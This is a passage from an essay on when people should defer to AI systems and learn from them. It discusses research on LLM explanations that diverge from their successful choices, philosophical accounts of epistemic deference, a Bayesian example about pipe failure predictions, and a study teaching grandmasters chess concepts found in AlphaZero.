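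A good record of answers is also little evidence that the explanations are right. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models choose settings for machine learning and tune compilers, the programs that translate code for a computer to run. He compared how often their choices worked with how often their explanations matched what happened. Where the models could observe little of what determined the outcome, their choices worked more often than their explanations matched, by 31 percentage points. In the other domain, the explanations did better by 30 points. The explanations sounded equally coherent in both domains.

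He tested only two domains, and the margin of error was wide. Still, his results suggest that the water company's system might be right that a pipe is about to split but wrong about why. Unlike Malfatti's science teacher, who could explain a theory she did not believe, such a system would give good advice but explain it badly. An engineer who trusted the explanation because the advice had worked would form a false belief about pipes.

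### When to defer

Even when the system has a good record, the engineer has to decide how much weight to give it against her own judgement. According to Bell, Rico Hauswald's analysis of epistemic authority allows AI systems to have it. Hauswald points out that people already defer to sources that have no beliefs or do not testify. In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Facchini and Termine denied that an AI system can be a genuine expert. They argued that a person who has successfully made a system part of her own thinking can form a "hybrid" agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. This account fits a radiologist who understands what the software has found better than the engineer, who could hardly make "quorled" part of her thinking.

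Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, compares two policies for using a system that is more reliable than its user. The first, which he calls AI preemptionism, is to replace your own reasons with the system's answer. The argument for this is that mixing your own opinion with a more reliable answer will make you less accurate. The second is to treat the answer as one strong reason among others.

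The two policies differ less than one might think. Suppose the engineer and the system each predict whether a certain pipe will split. The system is right 95% of the time and she is right 70% of the time, whatever the true answer, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the system is right is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.30}{0.95 \times 0.30 + 0.05 \times 0.70} \approx 0.89.$$

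She should therefore side with the system whether or not she counts her own opinion. When they disagree, she will be 95% confident in the system's answer if she ignores her opinion but only 89% confident if she counts it, which might be a reason to send someone to look. When they agree, counting her opinion raises her confidence to about 98%.

She has no opinion of her own about whether the network is quorled, so the two policies give the same advice. Lange accepts that replacing your own reasons is most attractive when you have none. But he fears that users will assume an impressive system has already considered whatever they know, and that they will find its mistakes harder to spot than a human expert's.

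Lange favours the second policy. He thinks users should defer by default except in four situations: the claim is outside the field in which people have validated the system, the system shows signs of bias or repeated error, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system has plausibly not considered. Under the first exception, the engineers should not defer to claims about "quorled" until they have tested such claims, at least through their consequences. The last exception can apply even to claims the user does not understand. If the engineer knows that workmen disconnected two hundred sensors overnight, she has good reason to doubt the morning's report even if she does not know what "quorled" means.

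### What four world champions learned from AlphaZero

People can do more than defer to a superhuman answer if they can learn the concept behind it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach new chess concepts from AlphaZero to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. AlphaZero is an AI system that learned chess only by playing against itself and came to play better than any human.

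The researchers first had to find the concepts. They took positions from AlphaZero's games and compared the line of play it ranked best with worse lines it had searched. For each comparison, they looked for a simple pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger in the better line, or weaker if the plan was to avoid something. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept and found other positions that showed it.

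Schut and colleagues next tested whether each concept was teachable, using earlier versions of AlphaZero as pupils. Each pupil initially chose the same move as the finished system in fewer than a fifth of the positions for that concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Pupils learned much more from examples of a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the remainder, keeping only the concepts they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human ones.

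Each grandmaster first tried to solve 12 to 16 puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally, they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
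|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants. They also admit that the players may only have learned to look for stranger moves than usual, though they think this is less likely with such experienced players. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to settle this. The study included a comparison of this kind for the AI pupils but not for the humans.

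One of the puzzles shows what there was to learn. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, where Black could attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but it draws the pawn forward, which weakens the defences around Black's king. A few moves later White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a terrible exchange. Here it leaves White better, but White would be lost if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before studying and two of four afterwards.

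Someone who follows this line understands why the bishop's detour works in this position, but it is harder to say whether the players understood the concept. On Hills's account, a person who understands something can draw the right conclusions in similar cases and explain it in her own words. The players' scores suggest that they became better at drawing the right conclusions. They also commented intelligently on particular moves, and one called an idea useful but "not natural". But Schut and colleagues found it hard to say exactly what the positions for that concept had in common. So the players probably gained some understanding of the positions and some ability to recognise new examples, but not a full enough grasp of the concept to teach it.

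Testimony played only a small part in this. AlphaZero's continuations in effect served as testimony about which moves were best, and the players had every reason to trust AlphaZero. That gave them knowledge they would not have had otherwise, since they had often rejected those moves, and a reason to look for merits in a move that seemed wrong. But they had to find the merits for themselves, much as Gordon had to draw her own diagrams after the lecture on Davidson. They also needed exceptional preparation, and most people would learn very little from the same continuations.

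A more talkative system might do better. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) recommends coining new words for machine concepts, partly because a familiar word encourages us to assume that the machine's concept matches ours. The paper offers new words as a way to refer to such concepts briefly, which is different from understanding them. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) describes a hypothetical version of AlphaZero that could hold a conversation. It would work out what a player already understood, set puzzles just beyond that level and answer questions. Schut and colleagues suggest the simpler approach of letting players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero would respond.

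The water company could teach "thrummy" in a similar way, with recordings of pipes and the system's label for each. If it tried this with "quorled", the engineers would never learn to recognise a quorled network, but they could not easily tell whether no human could learn the concept or the teaching was poor. The grandmasters did worse than before on two of AlphaZero's concepts after seeing a handful of examples of each, but this does not show that no human could learn those two.
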